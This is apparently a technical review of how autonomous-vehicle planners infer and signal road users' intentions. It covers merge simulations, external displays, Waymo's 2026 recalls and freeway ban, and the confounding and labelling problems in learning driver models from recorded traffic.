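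In a last simulation, the car could also flash its headlights, for a small points penalty. The pedestrian took a flash to mean "you go first". The car flashed often despite the penalty, recognised a reckless pedestrian sooner, and settled the crossing order faster. This shows that a POMDP planner can treat an explicit signal as another action, with a penalty and an expected benefit. The benefit depends on the pedestrian understanding the signal, which the researchers built into the model. The meaning of a flash is less clear on a real road. Britain's Highway Code, for instance, tells drivers to flash only to show that they are there.

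### Two drivers who read each other's motion

In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) model a merge in which each driver, unlike Hsu and colleagues' pedestrian, has beliefs about what the other car will do. They object that game-theoretic models leave out communication by assuming that each player already knows the other's aims and needs only the current positions and speeds. In their model, drivers know nothing about each other at first and learn from how the other car moves.

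Each driver has a plan for the next four seconds, chosen to minimise

cost = Σ [ (speed − preferred speed)² + (acceleration)² ]

The driver first plans without considering safety. Separately, the driver keeps a belief about where the other car will be at 16 moments over the same four seconds, with a bell curve of possible positions for each moment. From the plan and the belief, the driver works out the probability of a collision at each moment and takes the highest as the perceived risk. If the risk stays below a personal threshold, the driver keeps the plan. If it rises above that, the driver looks for a new plan with an acceptable risk, starting with small changes to the old one. A driver who is braking will therefore try braking harder before trying to speed up.

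In the terms used here, the threshold is a trait and the plan is an intention. The intention changes when the situation becomes too risky, which is more realistic than a constant chance of switching.

Suppose, using the model's values, that the other car has been doing 10 m/s. The driver expects it to be 40 metres further on in four seconds, with a spread of about 6.7 metres because the car might brake or accelerate hard. Once the driver sees the car doing 9 m/s, the belief updates. The expected distance falls to 36.6 metres, and the spread shrinks by more than half, to 2.5 metres.

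This update's weakness appears when the other car then speeds up to 11 m/s. The expected distance goes back to 40 metres, but the spread shrinks again, to 1.8 metres. The simulated driver has become more certain about what comes next, when seeing the other driver brake and then accelerate should have made it less certain. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. The filters described earlier deal with it by allowing for a change of mind at every step.

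Siebinga and colleagues ran several simulated merges, with both cars about 50 metres from the point where their roads joined:

- One car was doing 10 m/s and the other 9 m/s, so that they would just miss each other by 20 centimetres. The faster driver sped up slightly to widen the gap, although nothing in the cost rewards a gap.
- With a small head start for the slower car, the two would have collided. Both drivers braked, and after about a second the faster one changed strategy and accelerated through.
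- With equal speeds and different thresholds, the more cautious driver slowed early and the bolder one went first.
- Raising one of the cautious driver's settings slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3, reversed this order. The cautious driver's search for a safer way to brake failed at one point, so they accelerated instead.

The second merge resembles two people who both stop at a doorway and then both start again. The last merge shows that a tiny difference can decide who goes first when the drivers are evenly matched. If real merges are like this, no planner can reliably predict the outcome from a distance, and an early signal from either driver could be valuable because even a small influence can change the outcome.

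This simulation produces plausible behaviour but does not test it against real drivers. In the first merge, the cars ended up 6.4 metres apart, measured front to front, whereas averages measured on three Dutch motorways ranged from 12.6 to 36.1 metres. The simulated drivers also never signal on purpose; each carries out its plan while the other watches. The framework could include deliberate signals, and Siebinga and colleagues suggest adding a driver who slows down purely to show that the other can go. Engineers could also use such a model in place of human drivers when testing a planner, but this version runs too slowly for real time.

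### What people use in traffic

For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six places in three European countries. Drivers seldom sounded the horn or flashed their headlights, and both drivers and pedestrians rarely used hand gestures.

That is strong evidence that people can usually manage without explicit signals. It is weaker evidence about what the movements meant, because an observer can record that a driver slowed down but not whether the driver did so to inform the pedestrian. Siebinga and colleagues cite the same study to support the view that road users actively communicate their plans. Explicit signals can also matter a great deal despite being rare, if people save them for encounters that movement alone doesn't settle. Pedestrians crossing a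 street have more time to watch a car than a driver has in a fast merge.

Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler (2020), in *After You?!*, put drivers in a simulator where the road narrowed to one lane and an autonomous car was coming the other way. Drivers got through faster when a display on the front of the car showed who should go first. In a later simulator study, *Communication via Motion* (2021), Rettenmaier and colleagues had the car signal with its position on the road instead, moving towards the edge to yield and towards the middle to show that it would go first. Both kinds of signal suit the bottleneck, where the two drivers face each other at low speed and have nobody else to watch. In the merge, the human driver is behind or alongside the autonomous car and may not see a display on its front.

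In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied videos that people had posted of Waymo's cars and of Teslas running Full Self-Driving software in real traffic. The cars sometimes failed to yield to others, and sometimes failed to go when others had yielded to them. The second mistake is also risky, because a driver who slows down for an autonomous car and gets no response will eventually go, perhaps just as the car does. People post videos that they find striking, so the collection can't show how often these mistakes happen.

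The same kind of error occurs when a person misreads a car, as did the driver mentioned at the start who mistook a gap between two self-driving cars for an invitation. A car's motion signals things to people even when its planning doesn't account for this, and some of those signals will be false.

### Displays and lamps on the car

A display can help most when a car's motion reveals little about what it will do. Pedestrians can't tell from a stationary car's motion whether it is waiting for them, letting out a passenger or broken down. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is a 50% chance that the car will wait, and a display indicating this is 20 times as likely to appear on a car that will wait as on one that won't. Seeing the display raises the pedestrian's estimate to 95%. If the car's braking had already raised the estimate to 90%, the display would raise it only to 99.4%.

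Mercedes-Benz and Nissan have shown concept cars with external displays, and Google patented a system for notifying pedestrians. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) cites field experiments in which showing pedestrians a car's intention had a positive effect.

In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) give designers a framework for choosing what to convey, when and how. A car could use light, sound or vibration to show its present state, the reason for its behaviour or what it will do next. They recommend short, simple signals when time is tight, because too much information can make people perform worse. They also note that lights are hard to pick out in cluttered surroundings and that sounds can get lost in noise. The framework helps to explain why displays are harder to design than they look, but it does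 not test any signal.

The first objection to displays is that they give people more to learn. A turn indicator works because every car has one and every driver knows what it means. If each manufacturer invents its own symbols, a pedestrian has to learn several sets and recall the right one within a second or two.

It may also be unclear who a signal is for. Li, Chiossi and colleagues describe an existing classification that separates signals for one person, for several particular people and for everyone nearby. Everyone nearby can see a lamp on a car, even if it is meant for one person. If a car shows "go ahead" to a pedestrian on the left, a cyclist on the right may take it as permission too. Motion has the same problem, but people know that a car braking ahead of them may be braking for somebody else, whereas a written invitation looks more personal.

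The most serious objection to these displays is that people may trust them too much. An accurate display of one car's plan can still endanger a pedestrian who steps out in response without checking for another car in the next lane. The plan can also change. If an emergency vehicle approaches, a car that has just shown "go ahead" has to withdraw the signal when someone is already walking. A company also can't display its cars' plans while keeping drivers unsure whether those cars will yield, as some of the planners in the previous section do.

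Marker lamps avoid some of these problems because they show only that the automated system is driving. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise marker lamps for its cars. California's permit covered test vehicles for two years, and Nevada's approval covered production cars from the 2026 model year. These approvals applied to one manufacturer in two states, so they did not establish a common rule.

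A lamp that marks a car as autonomous could stop people from looking for eye contact with someone who isn't driving, and could help them understand why the car is behaving oddly. But it doesn't show whether the car will yield. It could also help drivers pick out a car they expect to give way, which matters if the shorter gaps drivers accept in front of Waymo's cars are partly exploitation.

### Messages between cars

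Cars can also send their plans by radio. The engineering standards body SAE distinguishes sharing a car's present status from sharing its intent, meaning what it will do next. The receiving car need not agree to anything, and the sender follows its announced plan however the receiver responds.

Mahajan and Zhang tested such messages in a simulated merge between two autonomous cars, with four simulated human drivers around them. The car on the highway picked one of four plans at random and kept to it for the whole encounter: carry on as before, move left, speed up or slow down. The merging car learned by trial and error how to join the highway, with or without a message announcing the plan.

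| What the highway car was going to do | Training runs that failed to produce crash-free merging, with messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0% | 20% |
| Move left | 0% | 0% |
| Speed up | 0% | 0% |
| Slow down early or at a middling point | 0% | 20% |
| Slow down late | 0% | 40% |

There were only five training runs of each kind, so 20% is a single run. The merging car's average reward is better evidence, because it was higher with messages in every case. The difference was largest when the highway car slowed down late. The reward was then 2.7 with messages and −0.1 without. With a message that the highway car would slow down, the merging car went in front at full speed, but without one it dropped in behind the highway car, which was already slowing.

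The highway car drove the same way under all four plans until it reached the point where it changed speed or lane, so no filter could tell the plans apart before then by observing the car. Messages gave the receiver that information in advance. Announcing a plan also commits the sender to it, so the receiver doesn't have to allow for a change of mind.

That commitment is a disadvantage if something unexpected happens. The simulation didn't include lost, late or false messages, and its human drivers couldn't send or receive messages at all. A car could show people its plan on their phones or dashboards, but most of the objections to displays would still apply, and it would also distract them.

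### Understanding a person's directions

People also signal to autonomous cars. Another driver may wave the car through, and a police officer may direct traffic by hand. To use a gesture, the car has to detect it, interpret it, and decide whether the person was addressing the car.

In the merge, suppose the human driver waves. The car is 70% sure that the wave was for it, and a driver who waves a car through lets it in 95% of the time. If the wave was for someone else, the chance of yielding stays at 60%. The overall chance is then

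0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845

With the point values used earlier, the car should commit immediately only if the probability is above about 95%, so it should still creep forward first. The wave raises the value of creeping from 2.8 points to 6.0. A wave is useful even when it's unclear who it was for, as long as the planner treats it as evidence of what the person will do rather than a guarantee.

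An officer's gesture is different because it tells drivers what they must do, rather than what the officer is about to do. The instruction also stays in force after the gesture ends. Once an officer has held up a hand to stop a lane, drivers wait until the officer releases them, even if the officer turns away to deal with other traffic.

A filter for changing intentions is poorly suited to an order, such as "stop", that only another order can cancel. With the 10% chance of switching used earlier and no new evidence, the filter's probability that "stop" still applies would fall from 100% to 55% after ten steps, which is sensible only for a driver who might change their mind. This example is illustrative and does not describe any particular company's software. Engineers need a separate state for the last instruction, which changes only when the person in charge changes it.

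In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises further difficulties. The car may lose sight of the person directing traffic. That person may not be a police officer, and may wave the car through a red light. An officer may also direct the car onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive. Perfect gesture recognition would not solve any of these problems, because each depends on who has authority and over what.

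### Waymo's recalls and freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American urban areas, had trouble with several of these signals in 2026. On 20 November it announced two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. One recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had fixed with a software update before it filed the recall. The other concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

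Rivers says the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In one case, on 5 November, three of the company's cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company corrects the problems. The ban covers Waymo's driverless permits for both public service and testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the halt to Waymo's freeway service in California as the second in a year.

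The most widely viewed incident took place on 6 November on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold all the lanes back so that crews can clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past. Accounts of what it did next differ:

- Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating before an officer closed the gap.
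- Rivers writes that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder.
- Hogan writes that it "tried to blow right by".

According to the Highway Patrol, whose account Potter takes from a local television station, several officers used their patrol cars to block the car. The car then fell back into line. Officers had no contact with Waymo before or after. They had first relied on a signal that every driver was supposed to understand, and they blocked the car when that failed.

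It would be easy to take all this as proof that autonomous cars can't read people's intentions, but most of it concerns something else.

| Failure | What the car had to work out | Does it concern intentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | That the lane was shut | No. Signs, cones and barriers mark a closure, and nobody's plan is hidden |
| Stopped school buses | That the bus's stop signal was still on | No. The signal is explicit and has one meaning |
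| Manually controlled intersections | What a person's gesture meant, and how long it applied | Partly. The car must interpret a person, but the person is giving an order |
| The traffic break | That the patrol cars meant to keep everyone behind them | Yes |

The freeway ban stems mainly from the first row. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department based its finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" on "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and listed the traffic break as a separate incident. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator for an earlier recall, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. A better model of other drivers' intentions would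 not have helped the cars recognise the signs, although a planner might have detected that every other car was leaving the lane.

Even a clear, explicit signal doesn't guarantee that an autonomous car will respond correctly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off before it had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it.

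The traffic break is the clearest remaining example of a failure to read an intention. Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but slowing down anyway, reasoning that a police officer weaving across the road with lights flashing doesn't want to be overtaken. The gap beside the patrol cars was physically open, so a planner that detected only slow vehicles and free space would have had good reason to drive into it. A planner with a list of intentions would have done no better unless the list included "hold everyone back", which an ordinary driver almost never intends.

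## Learning intention models from traffic data

Planners that track intentions need estimates of how often drivers change their minds, how likely a driver who means to yield is to slow down, and how both depend on what the autonomous car does. Researchers often choose these values by hand. Recorded traffic could be a better source because it contains millions of real encounters, but it doesn't include the drivers' intentions, which are what the planner most needs.

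### What a recording contains

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 400,000 nine-second scenes. Each includes a map and the positions of up to 128 cars, recorded ten times a second. The dataset doesn't include drivers' pedal and steering inputs, so Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had to calculate them from the cars' motion for *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. For *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) used a much larger private dataset of 19 million scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. That dataset also records whether each car had its turn signal on.

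Neither collection includes data on what drivers meant to do or where they were looking. Researchers could collect some of this by filming drivers or questioning them afterwards. But nobody can record what a driver would have done if the other car had stayed in its lane, because each encounter happens only once.

### Labels made with hindsight

Researchers training a model to recognise intentions need examples labelled with the driver's intention, which they usually infer from what the driver did next. In *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, a sample is labelled as a left or right lane change if the car changes lanes within a set time, and as "no lane change" otherwise. Kılınç and colleagues used a similar rule, which treats drivers who give up a lane change as never having intended one.

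Suppose 100 drivers intend to change lanes, but 25 drop the plan because the gap closes. Only 75 cases would be labelled as lane changes. A model that recognised all 100 intentions would appear to be wrong about 25 of them, so training would discourage it from recognising intentions that drivers later drop.

These 25 drivers matter most to an interactive planner because they changed their intention in response to someone else's driving. A model trained on the labels instead learns that a driver beside a closing gap intended to stay in their lane all along.

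Data cleaning can remove further examples of drivers changing their minds. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) discards tracks with two lane changes in opposite directions within five seconds, because these are likely to be annotation errors, irregular ramp movements or behaviour outside the study's scope. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) removes seven samples by hand because of rapid lane changes or cars that wavered around the line. These choices are sensible for predicting ordinary lane changes, but they leave few examples of drivers who move over and then decide to come back.

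*Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) notes that people disagree about when a lane change begins, so for one dataset the researchers labelled the last three seconds before the car changed lanes. *Situation Assessment for Planning Lane Changes* (2018) treats the manoeuvre as starting when the car moves steadily towards the line at 0.213 m/s. Moments when a driver wanted to change lanes but judged it unsafe were harder to find. The usual solution is to assume that everyone who changed lanes first spent some time waiting for a suitable moment. If a driver decided suddenly, this wrongly labels a few seconds as waiting.

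### One motion, several explanations

The same motion can fit several combinations of intention, trait and skill. In the cooperation model described earlier, a driver yields if the merging car's time to the merge point is less than the driver's own time multiplied by the driver's cooperation level. If the merging car is 4 seconds from the merge point and the driver is 6 seconds from it, any driver with a level above 0.67 yields at once. A planner that sees the driver yield immediately therefore can't tell whether the level is 0.7 or 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* gives this as the reason its estimates did not settle on the exact cooperation level.

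Reaction time is also unknown. A driver with a cooperation level of 0.6 who reacts instantly starts to brake after one second, when the car is 3 seconds from the merge point and the driver is 5 seconds from it. A driver with a level of 0.7 who takes a second to react starts braking at the same moment, so the recordings would look the same. But if a faster car started 3 seconds from the merge point, the first driver would brake at once and the other would still take a second to react.

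Precise parameter estimates can obscure this ambiguity. In *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recordings of merges in which the merging car ended up behind the human driver. The fitted preferred braking rate averaged 61.9 m/s², about six times the acceleration due to gravity, compared with 2 m/s² for a normal driver in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation. A very high braking rate makes the closing-speed term in the model's formula almost disappear, so these recordings probably contained little information about drivers' preferred braking rates.

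### Few close encounters

Jeon and colleagues describe the available driving data as heavily biased towards scenes in which drivers go straight. They cite earlier work showing that a model can do well on standard benchmarks using only the state of its own car, so a high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about other people.

Tolstaya and colleagues developed a score for finding the useful scenes. It measures how much, on average, learning one car's future path changes the forecast for another:

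I(A, B) = Σ P(path of A) · D[ P(path of B | path of A) ‖ P(path of B) ]

Here D measures how far apart the two forecasts are. The score is zero if A's path gives no information about B's, and high if B is following A closely. Tolstaya and colleagues calculated it for 8.9 million pairs of vehicles and suggest using it to search large datasets for interactions, which are rare. *InterHub* (2024) addresses the same problem by extracting close encounters from several public datasets and putting them into a common format.

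But searching can't find events that nobody recorded. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) puts a learned driver model inside a POMDP planner for merging. The model predicted badly in near-collisions because its training data contained only normal driving. As a result, an action the planner rated as reasonable could be catastrophic when the car carried it out. The researchers therefore penalised the planner for getting too close in time to the car behind. This worked in their simulations, but the planner now avoids the situations its model can't predict, which may include some tight merges that would have been safe.

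### People recorded with other people

Drone recordings such as highD show people driving among other people. A model trained on them predicts how drivers respond when a human merges, who can look over at them, wave or refuse to yield. Drivers accept shorter gaps in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human-driven cars, which suggests that they may respond differently to an autonomous car.

Recordings made by autonomous cars help in learning intention models, but they show how people responded to one company's software at one time. If the company makes its cars more assertive, people may respond differently than they did in the old recordings. *InterHub* reports that studies have reached conflicting conclusions about how people's encounters with each other differ from their encounters with autonomous cars, partly because each study used a narrow range of data.

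### Why drivers seem more willing than they are

A model can also go wrong because the people in the recordings chose when to merge. Suppose half of drivers are cooperative, and human mergers can tell which ones. They merge in front of 90% of cooperative drivers and 10% of the others. After a merge, cooperative drivers yield 95% of the time and the others 20%. For 400 drivers, this gives:

| | Cooperative | Others | All |
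|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| A human merges in front | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| The driver then yields | 171 | 4 | 175 |
| Would yield if a car merged in front of everyone | 190 | 40 | 230 |

In the recordings, drivers yield after 175 of 200 merges, or 87.5%. But only 230 of 400 drivers, or 57.5%, would yield to an autonomous car that merged regardless of who was there. With the point values used earlier, where committing earns 10 points if the driver yields and loses 40 otherwise, the recorded rate makes committing appear to be worth 3.75 points on average, when its true average for this car is −11.25.

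Statisticians call this confounding. The driver's character affects both whether a human merges and whether the driver yields, so the two go together more often than merging alone would explain. In symbols, with c for the driver's character, the recordings give

P(yield | merge) = Σ P(yield | merge, c) · P(c | merge)

but the planner needs

P(yield | do(merge)) = Σ P(yield | merge, c) · P(c)

The term "do(merge)" means that the car merges regardless of what kind of driver is there. The formulas differ only in the last factor. Cooperative drivers make up 90% of the drivers humans merge in front of, but only 50% of all drivers.

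A larger dataset would not correct this, because a billion recorded merges would still give 87.5%. It would help to know which cues the human mergers used. If they noticed that cooperative drivers left a little more room, a model could use the same cue, and the car could choose its merges as people do. But if they relied on a nod or a glance, a recording of positions and speeds wouldn't include that cue.

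### Seeing a plan and carrying it out

Tolstaya and colleagues trained a neural network to make plan-conditioned predictions, a task they call conditional behaviour prediction. In 95% of training examples, the network received one car's actual future path, and in the rest it received none. It could therefore forecast with or without a given path, and comparing the two forecasts gives the interaction score above.

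Knowing the other car's path reduced the average forecast error by 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14. On Argoverse, a public benchmark that uses a different error measure, the reduction was only 0.8%. Neither figure shows how much of the improvement came from one car influencing the other. In one example, two cars in neighbouring lanes slowed together because a traffic light changed. Each car's path helped predict the other's, although neither driver was reacting to the other. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't tell correlation from causation.

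Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, showed how this can mislead a planner. In their simulation, a human and an autonomous car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is doing 8 m/s and the car 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first. The car instead accelerates hard to 10 m/s, which would bring it to the crossing point just before the human. Tang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the human's response:

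- The conditional forecast, which treats the car's whole path as something observed, had the human always yielding and the cars never colliding.
- When the car actually drove that path in repeated simulations, the human sometimes went first. Even those who yielded started braking much later than the conditional forecast suggested.

In ordinary simulated traffic, a car usually speeds all the way through the crossing only if the other driver has already slowed down. A forecast conditioned on the car's whole path therefore uses the end of that path as evidence of what the other driver did at the beginning, as if that driver had known the plan in advance. A real driver can respond only to what the car has done so far.

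Tang and colleagues propose interventional prediction, which forecasts what would happen if the car followed a plan regardless of what the other driver did. At a minimum, the forecast for the next two seconds must not depend on what the car will do after that. They tested this on Trajectron++, a prediction network, using recorded traffic from the nuScenes dataset. Before predicting anything, the network received a summary of the car's whole six-second plan. The last four seconds of the plan accounted for nearly 40% of the plan's contribution to accuracy over the first two seconds. Removing the summary reduced their contribution to almost nothing.

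| What Trajectron++ knows about the car's plan | Average error, best of six forecasts | Error at the end, best of six | Likelihood score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 m | 4.02 m | 1.86 |
| The whole plan from the start | 1.61 m | 3.76 m | 1.61 |
| One step at a time | 1.61 m | 3.72 m | 1.77 |

The version with the flaw has a clearly better likelihood score, so a developer who chose a model on accuracy alone could end up with one that is too optimistic about how people will respond. The effect on distances was small here, about a centimetre over the first two seconds, but most recorded scenes involve little interaction. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how the flaw would affect a car in a close merge.

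The confounding problem in the merge remains even after information about the future is removed. The drivers there were cooperative or not before anyone merged, so a model that received the plan one step at a time would still learn the 87.5% figure. Tang and colleagues call their condition only the basic requirement. Ideally, the model would be accurate for any plan the car might consider, but they consider this generally unachievable with recorded data. They suggest adding a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner doesn't rely on the model's forecasts for those plans.

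### Attempts to correct for hidden causes

Newer prediction networks often meet Tang and colleagues' basic requirement by design. *MotionLM*, by Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) at Waymo, predicts two cars' movements half a second at a time, basing each prediction only on what both cars have done so far. As with SMART in INTERACT, the software can fix one car's movements and have the network predict the other's. Seff and colleagues say the result approximates an intervention when there are no hidden common causes, but that recordings alone are not enough, in general, to learn the effects of interventions.

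*CausalVAD* (2026) tries to correct for common causes directly. It learns a small dictionary of typical contexts and averages over them, which reduces the influence of contexts that merely tend to accompany an action. This applies the second merge formula, with the learned contexts in place of the driver's character. On nuScenes, the network's planned paths averaged 0.54 metres from the recorded ones, 27% closer than those of the network it builds on, and its collision rate was 75% lower.

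The test measured these gains by comparing the plans with fixed recordings, so it can't show whether the network predicts people's responses any better. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) criticises *CausalVAD* and similar methods for choosing the common causes from learned features or preset attributes without independently checking that they are causes. In the merge, if cooperative and uncooperative drivers appear equally often in every learned context, averaging over the contexts still gives 87.5%.

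*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes two other approaches. One replaces a road user's motion with zero, average or random motion, treats the resulting forecast as the bias from the surroundings, and subtracts it from the original forecast. This might correct a model that predicts right turns at a junction because most of the recorded pedestrians turned right there. The other approach estimates a probability distribution for the unobserved cause and averages over samples from it. That is closer to what the merge requires, but the estimate depends on assumptions that the recordings can't confirm. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions, because making a forecast depend on an action doesn't by itself show what would happen under an action nobody took.

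A more direct remedy is to collect data while randomizing some of the car's actions. Suppose an autonomous car chose at random between two safe times to start edging over. Its choice wouldn't depend on who was behind it, so any difference in how often drivers yielded would measure the effect of starting earlier. Sadigh's driving study did something similar by comparing the same people's responses to cars with different goals. Such experiments work only for actions that are safe with every kind of driver, which excludes the bold merges where the bias is most dangerous.

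### Learned models inside planners

In 2018, Chen and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by telling people what kind of driver to be. Ten licensed drivers aged 22 to 30 used a simulator to interact with a robot car that an experimenter controlled. Each drove eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, which gave 160 labelled recordings. Chen and colleagues used these to learn one model for each type of driver. Each model predicts the driver's acceleration from both cars' speeds, distances to the possible collision point, and most recent actions. Predictions were poor without the recent actions, and including more than two steps of them brought no further improvement. This suggests that people were responding to the robot car, but only over a short period.

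The planner earns a bonus for probing, which means taking actions that would change its belief about the driver's type. It multiplies this bonus by an estimate of how safe the action is, based on how often the experimenter took it in the same situation. Chen and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each of six scenarios. Where probing was safe, the planner reached its goal sooner than one that didn't probe, with near-misses in under 2% of runs. Where probing was dangerous, it had far fewer near-misses than a planner that probed without the safety estimate.

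Recording the driver's type also helps with confounding. The experimenter may have gone first mostly when a participant seemed conservative, but because the type is known, the model can learn each type's response separately. To know the type, Chen and colleagues had participants act it out, so the behaviour was not natural. Each participant had their own idea of "aggressive" and kept to one role for the whole encounter. The tests also used simulated drivers that ran on the planner's own learned models. Chen and colleagues expected frequent replanning to cope with changes of intention, but left testing this to a future study with people.

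Li, Sun and colleagues used real traffic instead. From drone recordings of a motorway ramp, they took 115 merges in which the merging car got in front of the driver behind the gap and 75 in which it had to drop in behind. They fitted a separate set of driver-model settings to each group. They also trained a yielding classifier, a simple formula that estimates the chance of yielding from the cars' speeds and spacing and the merging car's sideways position:

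P(yield) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·f))

where f lists these measurements and θ gives the weight of each. If the result is above 0.85, the planner predicts that the driver will follow the merging car, using the settings from the successful merges. Otherwise, it predicts that the driver will ignore the merging car, using the other settings.

In simulation, the planner merged successfully in 497 of 500 trials, while a version that predicted the other drivers with standard textbook settings succeeded in 437. The comparison favoured the learned model, because the simulated drivers used the same kind of model with settings drawn from the same fits. In 190 of 200 recorded merges, the planner found a path that avoided collisions with the other cars as they moved in the recording. This is a harder test of prediction, but it can't show whether the recorded drivers would have yielded to the planner's car.

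The method discards much of the planner's uncertainty by treating a driver with an 86% chance of yielding as certain to yield, and one with an 84% chance as certain not to. The labels also depend on two people's decisions. A merging driver who drops in behind may have met someone who refused to yield, or may never have tried to get in front. So the classifier predicts who will end up in front, which isn't quite the same as who is willing to give way. Li and colleagues' model formally keeps each driver's willingness fixed, but the classifier's prediction can change as the cars move because the planner reruns it while simulating the future.

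*Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) learns driver behaviour during the merge and uses no recorded traffic data. The car uses a particle filter to estimate one parameter of the driver model, the cooperation level of the driver behind the gap. All other parameters are fixed. The car plans the merge with POMCPOW. In 500 simulated trials per planner, half of the drivers had a cooperation level of 1 and half had a level of 0.

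| Planner | Hard braking with cooperative drivers | Hard braking with uncooperative drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the cooperation level | 0% | 0% |
| Assumes everyone is uncooperative | 0% | 0% |
| Assumes everyone is cooperative | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Ignores the question and follows a noisy Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 100% |

These results show that assuming cooperation is dangerous, but they show little benefit from estimating it. A planner that always assumed the lowest level of cooperation also never caused hard braking, and it merged sooner in front of cooperative drivers because it sped up to get ahead of them. Estimating cooperation should help more where that assumption would leave the car waiting, but in this scenario, by design, the car could escape the conflict by accelerating.

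The researchers' method learns only one number, the driver's cooperation level, so it can produce a useful estimate within seconds and without labels. It works only if the driver follows the assumed rule. The researchers assumed that the cooperation level stays fixed during an encounter, and they tested only drivers at one extreme or the other. They left drivers who change their behaviour partway through for future work.

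### Intentions that nobody names

Large prediction networks may make these hand-made categories unnecessary. *MotionLM* has no variable for intention and learns only to predict each car's next half-second movement from 169 possible movements. When Seff and colleagues published it, it ranked first on Waymo's benchmark for predicting pairs of interacting road users. In one scene, its most likely forecast had a turning car yield to a cyclist, and its second had the car turn before the cyclist arrived, although the network was never given "yield" and "go first" as categories.

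This approach has an advantage over hindsight labels because the network learns from the motion itself, including cases where a driver starts to move over and then gives up. A network that takes in recent motion can also revise its forecast when the driver's behaviour changes, without anyone having to choose a switching probability.

Jeon and colleagues looked for evidence that such networks predict where other cars will go. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict a nearby car's future position from a network's internal activity. The probes did better with this activity than with the network's raw input, so the networks had learned something in training about where other cars were going. The researchers then altered the internal activity, either to move another car's predicted position into the network's planned path or to correct a mistaken prediction. The plan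 changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network trained to imitate drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

This is good evidence that the networks use forecasts of other cars, but weaker evidence that they represent drivers' intentions. The probes placed each car in a grid of squares 12.5 metres across. A driver who brakes gently at 1 m/s² for four seconds ends up only 8 metres behind where they would otherwise have been, so the car can end up in the same square whether the driver yields or goes first.

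The first two networks also failed to anticipate collisions in time to avoid them. Their internal activity showed the other car clearly only in the last second before the crash. They drove worse when Jeon and colleagues removed all the other cars, which should have made driving easier. More training data reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The networks had apparently learned to depend on the presence of other cars, partly for reasons unrelated to interaction.

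The main objection to relying on such networks is that they can forecast well without correctly modeling how people respond. In the merge example, a network that predicted the recordings perfectly would give an 87.5% chance of yielding after a merge, which would be 30 percentage points too high for a car that merged regardless.

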